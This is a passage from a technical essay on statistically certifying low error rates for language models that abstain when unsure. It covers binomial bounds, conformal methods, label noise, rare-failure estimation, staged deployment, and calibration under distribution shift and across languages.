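which gives 0.19%. At the 78% coverage they reported for their 1% target, the limit would be 0.24%, still without a single error. Their ImageNet experiments used about 25,000 images and 15 steps, which lowers the best case to 0.038%.

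The published bounds are also tighter than the paper's own equation gives. For the 1% target, the classifier answered 78.2% of the calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. The published bound is 0.99%, but for these counts the equation gives about 1.5% at a failure probability of 0.001/13. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a failure probability of around 12%. The error rate on the separate test images was 0.92%, below the target, but one successful test can't show whether the procedure fails once in a thousand times or once in eight. The 78% coverage at a 1% target is therefore better read as an experimental result than as a certified one.

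### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general method. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, using a p-value to measure how surprising the calibration results would be if that were true. For selective prediction, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers when the true error rate equals the target, which is the same binomial sum as before. A small p-value is evidence that the error rate at that threshold is at or below the target.

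The simplest version accepts every threshold with a p-value of at most d/K. The developer may then use any accepted threshold, such as the one with the highest coverage, without further correction.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing d among the thresholds. The developer orders them before seeing the calibration results, usually from strictest to most permissive, then tests each in turn at the full d and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate can occur only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most d, however many thresholds come after it.

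Confident errors are a problem for this procedure because it starts with the most confident answers. If the error rate is highest among those answers, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, the first test fails and the procedure stops before it reaches a threshold that might have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points, such as 20, and giving each a share of d.

A strict target raises the same difficulty even without confident errors. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images, a target of 15% and a d of 10%, and left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. At those settings, a threshold with 25 answers can pass with one error. For a target of 0.1% and a d of 5%, the sequence would have to begin at a threshold with at least 2,995 answers, because a threshold with fewer could not pass even if every answer were correct.

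### Certificates for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply these methods to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They set error-rate targets from 5% to 25% for seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used semantic entropy over ten samples as the confidence score. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring the error rate on the other.

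Certification often failed even at a target error rate of 5%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Qwen2.5-3B failed to get a certificate in 34 of the 100 splits, and Vicuna-7B failed in all of them. Qwen2.5-14B, the best model on these questions at this target, always got one and answered 66% of the questions.

In the same experiment, Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that adds √(ln(1/d)/2n) to the observed error rate. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA and a 5% target, the exact bound gave a certificate in every split, at 67% coverage, while Hoeffding's gave none. The difference grows quickly as targets become stricter. With no observed errors and a d of 5%, certifying a 5% target takes 59 answers with the exact bound and 600 with Hoeffding's. For a 0.1% target, the numbers are 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

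Their proof doesn't cover their published algorithm. The proof tests each of K thresholds at d/K, but the algorithm uses the full d for each, which they justify as fixed-sequence testing. Fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, but the algorithm goes through all the thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes.

In most of the experiments, the average error rate on the test questions was below the target anyway. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA. It got a certificate for the 5% target in only 14 splits, and its average test error in those splits was 5.5%.

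Even a valid procedure can issue certificates that are mostly false. The failure probability d limits how often a bad system gets a certificate, not how often a certificate is wrong. If d is 0.05 and a company tests 100 systems that all narrowly miss the target, up to about five will pass, and all of their certificates will be false. A certificate for a system that usually fails to get one therefore deserves suspicion.

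*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) uses a stricter target of 2%, with 500 calibration samples and a d of 5%. It reports an average coverage of 77% across eight sets of questions. For 500 samples, that coverage would mean 385 answers. By the exact bound, 385 answers can support a 2% target if at most two are wrong, so the sample size is plausible.

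The certificate is less convincing because the main theorem bounds the average of a likelihood statistic, not an error rate. The statistic measures how much more probable the model makes a token than a simple baseline does. Akter and colleagues' threshold formula includes neither the 2% target nor any record of which calibration answers were wrong. A confident error can have a high likelihood, so the formula alone cannot ensure an error rate below 2%. Their coverage figure is evidence of how well the score worked on those questions, but a certificate would still require the exact bound on labelled answers.

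### What conformal methods guarantee

Many papers on language models describe their guarantees as conformal. Conformal methods use calibration data to limit some kind of error without assuming anything about how the model works. They require the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. The guarantees can differ even when papers use the same name for them. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses "conformal risk control" for a limit on an average loss, while *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* uses it for a high-probability limit on selective risk.

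A guarantee on the average error rate still allows individual systems to exceed the target. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the share of wrong answers among those the system accepts, averaged over the choice of both calibration cases and new cases. They repeated one experiment 1,000 times with Qwen3-32B on MMLU, using 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 10%. The error rate was above 10% in 48% of the repetitions, but at most 11.4% in nine out of ten. With only ten calibration questions, it was at most 21.4% in nine out of ten repetitions.

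This weaker guarantee allows higher coverage. On the same task, Huang and colleagues accepted 72% of the answers, with an average error rate of 10.0%. Selection with Guaranteed Risk, at a failure probability of 20%, accepted 65%, with an average error rate of 7.6%. Someone labelling many datasets may reasonably prefer the average guarantee, since good and bad runs balance out, but a hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for a year has only one run.

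The difference is greatest when the calibration set contains no errors. Huang and colleagues' method then accepts every answer once the target multiplied by n + 1 reaches 1. For a target of 0.1%, that takes 999 calibration cases, about a third of the 2,995 that the exact bound requires when d is 5%.

They tested this situation on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, with a target error rate of 1% and a model that got one problem wrong. When the 100 calibration problems happened to include no error, the method accepted all 64 remaining answers. The single error had to be among them, so their error rate was 1.56%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over both these splits and the ones where the error fell in the calibration set.

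Other conformal methods return several candidate answers and limit the chance that none of them is right. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) first uses the exact binomial bound to decide how many answers to sample, with risk levels such as 5% on TriviaQA. It then removes unreliable candidates while limiting the chance of losing all the right ones. A result that contains both 5 mg and 50 mg would count as a success if either dose is right. This can help a doctor who chooses between them, but the guarantee does not limit the error rate of a system that has to give a single answer.

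Even a high-probability limit on selective risk applies only to answered cases as a whole. A system can meet its target overall but miss it badly for a small group of patients. When Huang and colleagues looked at three MMLU subjects separately, the error rate exceeded the target in one, machine learning, although the overall rate did not. Certifying each group requires a separate sample. With ten groups, a 0.1% target and a total failure probability of 5%, each group needs 5,296 answered cases without an error, or about 53,000 in all.

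### Wrong reference labels

All these methods count an error when the system's answer differs from the reference label. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, a system that makes no errors will still seem to make about 150 in 30,000 answers. A larger calibration set only measures this 0.5% more precisely. If the developer accepts the labels as they are, no amount of data can show that the system meets a 0.1% target.

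Real label sets are often worse than that. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Its own audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets removed 5.3% of the 69,168 questions, ranging from 0.6% of a set about culture to 18.2% of a medical one. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), expert reviewers had marked 9 of 373 MMLU questions (2.4%) as flawed, and automatic warning signs found fewer than half of them.

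Some medical labels are wrong because of the process that produced them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a set of clinical calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4 and partly from code. In one case, GPT-4 had probably confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the code counted one component of a coma score twice. A third question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. The right response was to abstain, but that would have counted as a failure under the original label.

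#### Cleaning the labels

The most useful evidence on what cleaning can achieve comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model seemed to get wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions and corrected three labels, which reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3.

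In eight of the fourteen benchmarks where this comparison was possible, faulty questions or labels caused more than half of the apparent errors. The share ranged from zero in two logic sets to 93% in one set of arithmetic problems. It was 5% for high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, so a developer can't assume that the remaining errors on a nearly solved benchmark all come from faulty questions or labels.

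The fifteen cleaned sets contain 3,000 questions in total. A model that answered them all correctly would just qualify for a 0.1% certificate at a d of 5%, for that mixture of questions. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since replaced, got 23 wrong. A perfect score on a single set is much weaker evidence. On the 150 questions that remain in the simplest arithmetic set, it shows only that the error rate is below 2%.

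Developers can use the same approach for a certificate by having experts recheck every answer that differs from its label. This is manageable in the example with 150 false errors, but it misses cases where the system's answer and the label are wrong in the same way. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are lower bounds for this reason. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were wrong or subjective, but so were 3% of the unflagged items. Matching mistakes are especially likely if a language model wrote the labels, since models tend to share errors.

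Experts also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their revised mathematics labels with those of an earlier expert review and found one disagreement, where the earlier reviewer had changed a correct label to a wrong one. One error in 100 is too few to estimate a rate, but a 0.1% error target requires labels that are wrong well under 0.1% of the time.

#### Automated graders

Using a language model to mark the answers makes labels cheap, but it adds the grader's errors to the system's. Graders also differ in how strict they are. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in a test set of human preferences between pairs of answers. At least two of three graders from different companies agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Simpler automatic marking can also be wrong. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if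 its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so their certificates for those questions limit the rate of dissimilar answers. An answer with a wrong date or number can still score above that threshold.

If the grader's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use two rates: t, the chance that the grader marks a wrong answer as wrong, and f, the chance that it marks a right answer as wrong. For a system exactly at the target r, the grader will report an error rate of

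f + (t − f) · r

The system therefore passes only if its reported rate is clearly below this value. In practice, t and f must be estimated from answers marked by people, so Feng and colleagues make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction works best at loose targets. One of the main comparisons has a target of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the grader. If the grader is good enough, using both sets of labels is more likely to certify a safe system than using the human labels alone.

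At a target of 0.1%, even a very accurate grader is a poor substitute for human labels. If f is 0.5% and t is 99.5%, the reported error rate would be 0.599% for a system exactly at the target and 0.5% for a perfect one, so the developer must know f very precisely to tell them apart. By Feng and colleagues' formula, a perfect system would need about 13,700 right answers marked by people to have an even chance of a certificate at a d of 5%, no matter how many more answers the grader marks. Accurate human labels for 2,995 of its answers would be enough to certify the same system without any grader.

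## Error rates too low to test directly

By the binomial bound, certifying an error rate of one in a million takes about three million answered cases with no errors. Checking them at one minute each would take an expert 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors.

### A million years of testing

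Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

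They also asked whether the history of a program's debugging could replace some of this testing. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

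Butler and Finelli found one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. A language model can fit this description, since a company can run millions of questions through many copies at once. But someone must judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than running the system. The exception therefore helps mainly where a reliable automatic check exists.

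### Failure-free operation as evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a person should gain from watching a system work perfectly. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it with the evidence. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

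((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion, this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours of perfect operation then give even odds of another thousand. The same formula works for cases instead of hours. If a system has answered 10,000 cases without an error, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will answer the next million without an error is about 1%.

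An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a strong conclusion, but mostly because of those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a thousand-hour test is meant to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to believe roughly the same thing before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

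Industries responded by not requiring software to meet such low error rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance for software in civil airliners set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could show that a program met one. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

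### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case, because human drivers provide a benchmark and the cars have now driven enough miles to test the prediction in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Human drivers in America had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

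| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

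The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These differences imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. The gap is large enough to conclude that Waymo has fewer serious crashes, even from a count of 3. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 86% below it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed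 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence on deaths alone is still too limited. At the average American rate, 271 million miles would include about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% standard, which requires 275 million miles. A single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. Its comparisons also leave out freeways, and they combine many versions of the software, so they don't establish the safety of the newest version alone.

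*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, replied to Kalra and Paddock by suggesting that crashes be measured instead of deaths. Crashes are more common, and seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever drives. Measuring crashes would take only about a million miles. This approach assumes that the same share of crashes is serious for human and automated drivers, which Waymo's figures do not support. About one in 18 of the human drivers' injury crashes was serious. At that rate, Waymo's injury crashes would have included ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number. The prediction was too pessimistic in this case, but a car with a rare and lethal fault could have few crashes and many deaths. Similarly, a language model that makes few errors could still do serious harm if an unusually large share of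 them are dangerous.

### Starting from prior evidence

A developer usually knows more about a system than its test record shows. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message on that list, came from someone who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues on this basis. They argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these support some confidence in it before it drives. The question is then how much safe driving adds to that confidence.

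Conservative Bayesian inference answers it without a complete prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 10⁻⁷. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after an error-free test. For a target of 10⁻⁶, this worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁷ and 10% just above 10⁻⁶, where a bad system is most likely to pass. If θ is the stated confidence, p₀ the error rate it refers to and r the target, then after n error-free cases

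odds of meeting the target ≈ θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(r − p₀))

In this example, about 830,000 error-free cases raise the confidence from 90% to 95%, instead of the three million needed without prior evidence. The reduction depends on the prior, and with an initial confidence of 50%, the developer would need 3.3 million cases. If the developer is 90% confident only that the error rate is at or below the target, p₀ equals r and the exponent is zero, so no amount of error-free operation raises that confidence.

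An obvious way to justify the assumption of 90% confidence in an error rate of 10⁻⁷ is a good record with earlier products. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten products. But we would have to know that each of those products met 10⁻⁷, and proving that by testing takes 30 million error-free cases per product. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

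### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling tests the inputs most likely to cause a failure more often than they occur in use, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of an input in use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). Suppose one question in a million contains a certain odd phrase, and the model fails on half of those. A tester who puts the phrase into half of the test questions will see failures in about a quarter of the tests. Each failure has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimated failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the true rate. Random testing would take two million questions on average to find one failure.

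In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They used very small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or computer code, and chose output tokens that the models ranked first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these rare outputs even once.

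Importance sampling gave better estimates than the alternatives tested. One version adjusted the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the score of the target output. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favoured the target, which let it find tokens that favour the target only in combination. But both versions have to find inputs that produce the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, and the estimate falls to zero. A developer who trusted that estimate would conclude that the failure never happens.

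The method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for the questions that doctors or lawyers will ask. In these experiments a computer could recognise the event immediately, but a person has to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

Auditors can use a simpler version when labels are the main cost. They mark some answers as suspicious, label a larger share of those, and weight the results to match the real mix. Active testing extends this by using the labels collected so far to choose the next cases. Suppose auditors mark 1% of the answers, and experts label 50,000 marked and 50,000 unmarked ones. Each error among the marked answers adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the estimated error rate, while each error among the unmarked ones adds about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times a target of one in a million. Even if experts find no errors in either group, the 95% upper bound on the error rate of the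 unmarked answers is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Showing that the overall error rate meets the target still takes about three million labels, unless there is a separate reason to believe that the unmarked answers are almost free of errors.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Another approach uses the pattern of near misses to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has seen. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations that determine the model's output and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. They then counted how often these produced the rare output. This method can give an estimate even when no search finds an input that triggers the failure. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

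The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related, particularly at extreme values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* attributes a tendency to overestimate rare events to this independence assumption. For a safety decision, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, though it can still lead auditors to look in the wrong place.

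Any extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Suppose a normal distribution and an exponentially falling curve both give a 1% chance that a measure of danger exceeds one level and a 0.1% chance that it exceeds a higher one. At the level where the normal distribution gives a chance of one in a million, the exponential curve gives about seven in a million. Where the normal distribution gives one in a billion, the exponential curve gives more than 150 times as much. A few thousand cases can't determine which curve is right, and Butler and Finelli's straight line through six bugs has the same weakness.

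The same 2026 work describes a method that divides the problem into steps. The method estimates the chance of reaching a moderately high score, then the chance of going higher from there, and multiplies the results. Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a million, and each step needs only a modest sample. This works if the score rises gradually on the way to a failure.

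### Why confident errors are hard to find

The model's uncertainty score often can't guide testers to confident errors. In the 10,000-case example, a tester guided by the score would label the middle group first, because 3.3% of its answers are wrong, compared with 0.5% in the top group. But with a strict threshold, the model abstains on the middle group, so those labels provide no information about the answers that people will rely on. All scores within the top group are equal, so they can't guide the search there.

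In some of Tan and colleagues' tests, self-consistent errors had lower semantic entropy than correct answers, so labelling the highest-entropy answers first would find these errors later than labelling at random. Extrapolation has a similar problem, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces no near misses to measure.

A signal from outside the model should guide auditors better. Fewer than a tenth of one model's self-consistent errors recurred in a second model, so auditors would find most of them by checking the answers on which the two models disagree. The shared errors would remain among the answers on which the models agree, where each error has the largest weight.

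Auditors can estimate the rate of confident errors without knowing where the errors are, by labelling a random sample of high-confidence answers. On average, the sample contains errors at the same rate as the rest, whatever caused them. In the 10,000-case example, labelling 600 of the 6,030 high-confidence answers at random would find about three of the 30 errors. The method assumes nothing about the model, but it requires many labels when errors are rare. If one high-confidence answer in a million is wrong, auditors will label a million answers on average to find one error.

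### Staged deployment

Staged deployment spreads the testing over the system's working life. The developer releases the system for a limited use, has experts audit a random sample of its answers, and expands the use as the upper bound on the error rate falls. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day, all above its threshold, and experts audit a random tenth of them. As long as they find no errors, the 95% bound falls like this:

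| Audited answers | All answers | Time | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 1 month | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 million | 10 months | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 30 million | 8 years | 1 in a million |

Checking the bound at each stage doesn't weaken it here, because the plan ends at the first error. A plan that allows one error from the start needs 4.7 million audited answers for the last row.

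People rely on the unaudited answers long before the bound reaches the target. If the true error rate is one in a million, the 30 million answers will contain about 30 errors, 27 of them unaudited. A worse system makes errors faster, but the auditors also find one sooner. Whatever the error rate, each error has a one in ten chance of being audited, so an average of nine will slip through before the auditors find one, and there is a 95% probability that no more than 28 will. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error they see, and do so immediately.

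Auditing only 1% of the answers would cut the daily work to a tenth, but the total number of labels would stay the same. An average of 99 errors would go undetected before the first was found, and auditing three million answers would take 80 years at the same volume. Whether 28 or 300 undetected errors are acceptable depends on the consequences of an error, so the early stages should take place in work where someone can still correct a wrong answer.

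Fixing an error found in an audit can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long period without failures. Developers can count the old audits towards the new version only if they assume that it is at least as safe as the old one. Without that assumption, a team that replaces its model every six months and audits 1,000 answers a day can never certify an error rate below about one in 60,000.

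## Inputs that drift from the calibration data or are built to raise confidence

A certificate holds only while the cases in use come from the same population as the calibration set, and the binomial bound gives no indication when they no longer do.

Suppose a system has a certificate for a 0.1% target and a true selective risk of exactly 0.1%. Then a new kind of case appears, such as scans from a new type of machine. These cases make up 1% of the answers, and the model gets half of them wrong with high confidence. The selective risk becomes

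0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.599%

which is about six times the target. The effect is larger if the new cases are 1% of everything that comes in. If the system used to answer 57% of cases, and all the new ones score above the threshold, they make up 1.74% of the answers and the selective risk is 0.97%.

A much smaller change can invalidate a certificate. If the true risk was half the target, the system misses the target as soon as one answer in a thousand is of the new kind. The calibration set can easily miss such cases while they are rare. If they made up one answer in 10,000 when the set was collected, a set of 3,000 answers had a 74% chance of containing none.

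The threshold doesn't help because the model's confidence in the new cases is high. Coverage rises slightly, so an operator who watches only the share of declined cases will see nothing wrong. Random audits of the answers can find the problem, since errors are now six times as common.

### Changes of prompt and material

A developer can also cause the shift by changing the prompt. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a 10% error target. With the usual prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 87% of the questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. With the same threshold and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it answered only 67% and got 20.3% of those wrong. A prompt in formal academic language made little difference. Recalibrating on answers to the reasoning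 prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

In the same experiments, moving to new material instead reduced the share of questions the models answered. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when the threshold was calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none. Lower coverage was the only harm, because the calibration questions were harder than the new ones. A threshold calibrated on easy questions and applied to hard ones would be more likely to let errors through.

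New labels restored coverage once there were enough of them. Certifying a 10% error rate with a 5% failure probability requires at least 29 answers without an error, so 25 labelled ARC questions were too few. With 100 labels, Llama's coverage was 56%, and with 500 it was back to 70%. Without new labels, giving more weight to the old calibration cases that most resembled the new ones raised coverage from 29% to 38%, but reweighting can't help with kinds of cases that the calibration set doesn't contain.

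A developer might add a second score that measures how unfamiliar a case looks. *ShiftGuard* tested one on CIFAR-10 images, using the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class. The test included no shifted images, so the results don't show whether the distance would detect a shift. On these ordinary images, adding the distance increased the number of confident errors. Among the 5,000 images ranked most confident, the classifier got 8 wrong when the score was only the entropy of the class probabilities and 34 wrong when the score also included the distance.

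### Groups that an average hides

A system with a valid certificate can still have a high error rate for some patients. Suppose 95% of a system's answers have an error rate of 0.02%, and the other 5%, which concern patients with a rare condition, have an error rate of 1.5%. The average is 0.094%, so the system meets its 0.1% target, but the error rate for patients with the rare condition is 15 times the target. If their share of the answers doubles to 10%, the average rises to 0.17% and the system misses its target, even though there are no new kinds of case and the model is as accurate as before on each kind.

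*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* measured how often this happens. It sorted the ARC questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence and calibrated on an equal mix. The test mix was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. The table gives the share of trials in which the overall error rate on the test questions exceeded the 10% target.

| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, more hard questions | Separate thresholds, more hard questions |
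|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The misses were usually small, since Qwen's average error rate after the shift was 9.9%. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%, so the misses were not just a result of defining difficulty by the model's own confidence.

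Even without a shift, the failure rates in the first column exceed the 5% the method is supposed to allow. The procedure tried 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, without correcting for the number of attempts. The calibration and test halves also came from the same 1,172 questions, so when the calibration half was unusually easy, the test half was unusually hard.

If every group has its own valid certificate, the overall error rate stays below the target whatever the mix of groups, because an average of rates below 0.1% is also below 0.1%. This protects against a change in the proportions of the groups, but not against a change within a group or a new kind of case that the developer files under an existing group.

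#### What separate guarantees cost

The full method certifies the whole set and each difficulty level at the same time. It cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48%, Llama's from 70% to 48% and Gemma's from 29% to 8%. For Qwen, about 11 of the 37 lost percentage points came from dividing the failure probability among five tests, and the rest came from calibrating the groups separately. Qwen's error rate on the questions it still answered was 1.8%, far below the 10% target. Much of the coverage was therefore lost because safety had to be proved with little data, as the calibration half had only 586 questions.

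*ShiftGuard* reports that on ordinary images, at a 5% target, its entropy score could certify 71% coverage with 250 calibration images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. A developer who splits 1,000 cases into four equal groups has only 250 for each.

Strict targets require very large samples when groups are small. With ten groups and a 0.1% target, each group needs the 5,296 error-free answers calculated earlier. For a group that accounts for 1% of the answers, that would take about 530,000 answers in total, unless the developer deliberately collects more of its cases.

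Once someone suspects that a group is failing badly, checking it takes only a few labelled answers. If half of the answers about scans from the new machine are wrong, a labelled sample of ten will almost certainly include an error. Thinking of the group in advance is harder. Groups based on the model's own confidence, like the difficulty levels above, don't help with confident errors, because those errors end up in the "easy" group.

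### One model in 17 languages

Grimbly (*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, 2026) compared models' confidence in English and 16 African languages. The main test gave professionally translated MMLU questions to seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option, its AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

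Grimbly then calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its own error rate on all the English questions. This target is lenient, since even Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models, got 18% of the English questions wrong. That share averaged only 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. A deployed system would probably do worse, because Grimbly chose each confidence threshold after seeing the results.

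The models were right about half as often in the African languages as in English, so even a perfect ranking would have allowed them to answer only 51% of the questions. Poor ranking reduced that to 7.6%. Recalibrating the scores for each language cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about 5, but coverage didn't improve because the ranking stayed the same.

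Confidence stated in words was even worse. In the African languages, its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, and its calibration error was 56 points. Recalibration cut that error to 4 points but again did not improve the ranking. For the three models on which Grimbly tested agreement among 10 samples and among 40, no agreement threshold met the English error rate.

Larger models did not close the gap. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Machine-translating the questions into English helped a little, raising accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06.

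The AUROC gap between English and the African languages could come from less informative confidence scores or from harder questions, and the two causes are hard to separate. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages on those questions, so the remaining gap could have either cause. Either way, a certificate based on English questions is not a reliable guide to the error rate for someone who asks in Wolof.

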